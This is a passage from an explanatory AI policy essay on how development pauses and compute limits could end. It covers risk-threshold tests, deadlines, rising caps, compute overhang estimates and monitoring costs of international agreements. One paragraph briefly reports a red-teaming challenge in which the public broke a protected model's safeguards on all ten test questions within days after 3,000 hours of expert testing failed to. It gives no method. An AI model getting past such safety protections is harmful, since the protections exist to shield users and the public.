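Safety tests link the end of a limit to its purpose. IFP would also use a test to start the restrictions, so companies would shift resources away from automated AI research only if that research crossed a stated risk threshold. AI Futures Project suggests letting outside assessors estimate each company's risk, with a maximum of, for example, a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, which it concedes is enormously high. If three companies each ran that risk for a year, the combined chance of catastrophe would be about 30%.

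Tests can also give false reassurance. In one example from Finke, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model give harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. Accident counts can be manipulated, because someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an accident.

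A regulator may be unable to promise both a safety standard and a date. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), illustrates this with rough guesses from the AI Futures Project. In the example, the most advanced model would be about 57 times too dangerous without further safety research. A laboratory that put all its compute into safety would still need about 17 months to reduce the danger enough, and the deadline allows 30 months for safety research and everything else. If safety research were half as productive as expected, it alone would take 34 months, so the regulator would have to miss the deadline or relax the standard.

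Raising a cap automatically avoids both a sudden end and repeated negotiations, but the rate is hard to choose because a fixed rate takes no account of what people learn. In a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox say Plan A's cap doubles every year, but the plan itself allows fourfold annual growth. After five years, the faster rate would allow 32 times as many chips as the slower one. As a safety condition, Plan A also allows its pause in capabilities to continue indefinitely if nobody has solved alignment.

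Governments may find it hard to end a limit by any of these rules. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) argues that temporary bans tend to last because the people who won them are still active when they expire, while the industry that opposed them has lost money and influence. Even when a ban ends, some restrictions usually remain. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called for a halt to experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Scientists replaced the halt with detailed safety guidelines the next year, and the rules are still stricter than they were before it.

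### What accumulates during a limit

Chips and research can keep improving while a limit is in force. When the limit ends, developers could use several years of improvements at once, so AI might advance much more suddenly than without one. People who study AI policy call this stored-up potential an overhang.

Its size depends on what the authority limited. A rough formula for the jump when the limit ends is

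J = h^T × m^T

where T is the length of the limit in years, h is the yearly growth in chips that developers own but may not combine for larger runs, and m is the yearly growth from methods they know but may not use. If developers can use an improvement throughout the limit, or if the limit stops it from happening, nothing accumulates and its factor is 1.

The table is based on the assumptions that chips grow 2.6-fold and methods improve threefold each year, and that any ceiling on training equals the largest run at the start. The results show how much more effective compute a developer could put into one run just after the limit ended than just before.

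| What the authority limits | What accumulates | Jump after 2 years | Jump after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of training runs | Chips | 7-fold | 119-fold |
| Size of runs and use of new methods | Chips and methods | 61-fold | 29,000-fold |
| Number of chips | Nothing | None | None |
| Number of chips and use of new methods | Methods | 9-fold | 243-fold |

Ending a limit on the number of chips causes no sudden jump, because developers have been using every chip and new method as they got it, and they still have to wait for factories to make more chips. The largest jump comes from ending a limit that let researchers discover methods but barred everyone from using them. Plan A would create this situation to some extent, because companies would publish new methods and governments would decide which were too dangerous. Forethought points out that a country that broke the agreement could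 adopt all the forbidden methods almost at once.

The MIRI draft restricts research as well as training, so mainly chips would accumulate while the limit was in force. Removing its very low ceiling would also multiply the jump in training compute by about 500, but that factor would only return developers to the scale of Grok 4.

A 119-fold jump in compute would speed up AI research by a smaller factor. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, which gives a factor of about 11, so a year's progress would take about five weeks. AI Futures Project's steeper estimate, described earlier, gives a factor of about 28, which would shorten that to about two weeks.

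### Whether the jump would happen

AI Impacts doubts that overhangs are common. It looked at several hundred graphs of technological progress and found only one case in which faster growth followed a pause caused by an outside event. That case was the land speed record, which nobody broke between 1939 and 1947. Large gains resumed only in 1963, when a jet-powered car first set the record. Engineers had kept improving aircraft engines in the meantime.

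One reason it gives is that bans seldom end completely. That should reassure people who fear a jump but worry those who fear a permanent limit. Another is that a ban on AI progress would reduce demand for AI chips, so chipmakers would improve them more slowly. If chips improved only 1.3-fold a year, the jump after five years would be less than fourfold. This second reason applies less to a limit on training alone, because companies would still buy chips to run existing models.

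Governments could make the jump smaller by also limiting chip production, or by allowing only inference chips, as the "hardwired pause" would. Either measure would be more burdensome while it lasted, because people could run fewer copies of existing models under the first and would have to replace their chips under the second.

The ceiling could also rise in steps, as Finke envisages. A ceiling that quadrupled every year after a five-year limit would catch up with the number of chips in about 11 years if that number kept growing 2.6-fold a year, or in about three and a half years if it stopped growing when the limit ended.

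Accumulated compute can also make an agreement unworkable before it is due to end. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, imagines a country that is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. While both countries pause, their chips double every six months. After two years, the trailing country could catch up in less than six months if it cheated. The leader would have less time to respond, so it would need more intensive monitoring to deter cheating. In Gan's example, this monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the period to 32 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. These values are illustrative, but even the longest period is shorter than the five years that Finke proposes and that Plan A's full pause would last.

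More countries and companies might also join a renewed race after a limit ends. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* reports the philosopher's concern that a moratorium could leave many developers just below the threshold, ready to start as soon as it ended. A chip limit would not prevent this if it divided chips more evenly than before.

A review of the scenario, *Plan A by AI 2040*, questions whether speed is the main danger. It argues that the risk depends heavily on how well people understand alignment when rapid progress begins, and that a long pause would improve their understanding. Having more compute after the pause could also help. In Gan's work on deadlines, compute quadruples in a year, so a laboratory that waited a year could follow its original development path with an eighth of its compute instead of half. It could use the rest for safety, but if the race resumed, it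 would have a strong reason to use it to get ahead.
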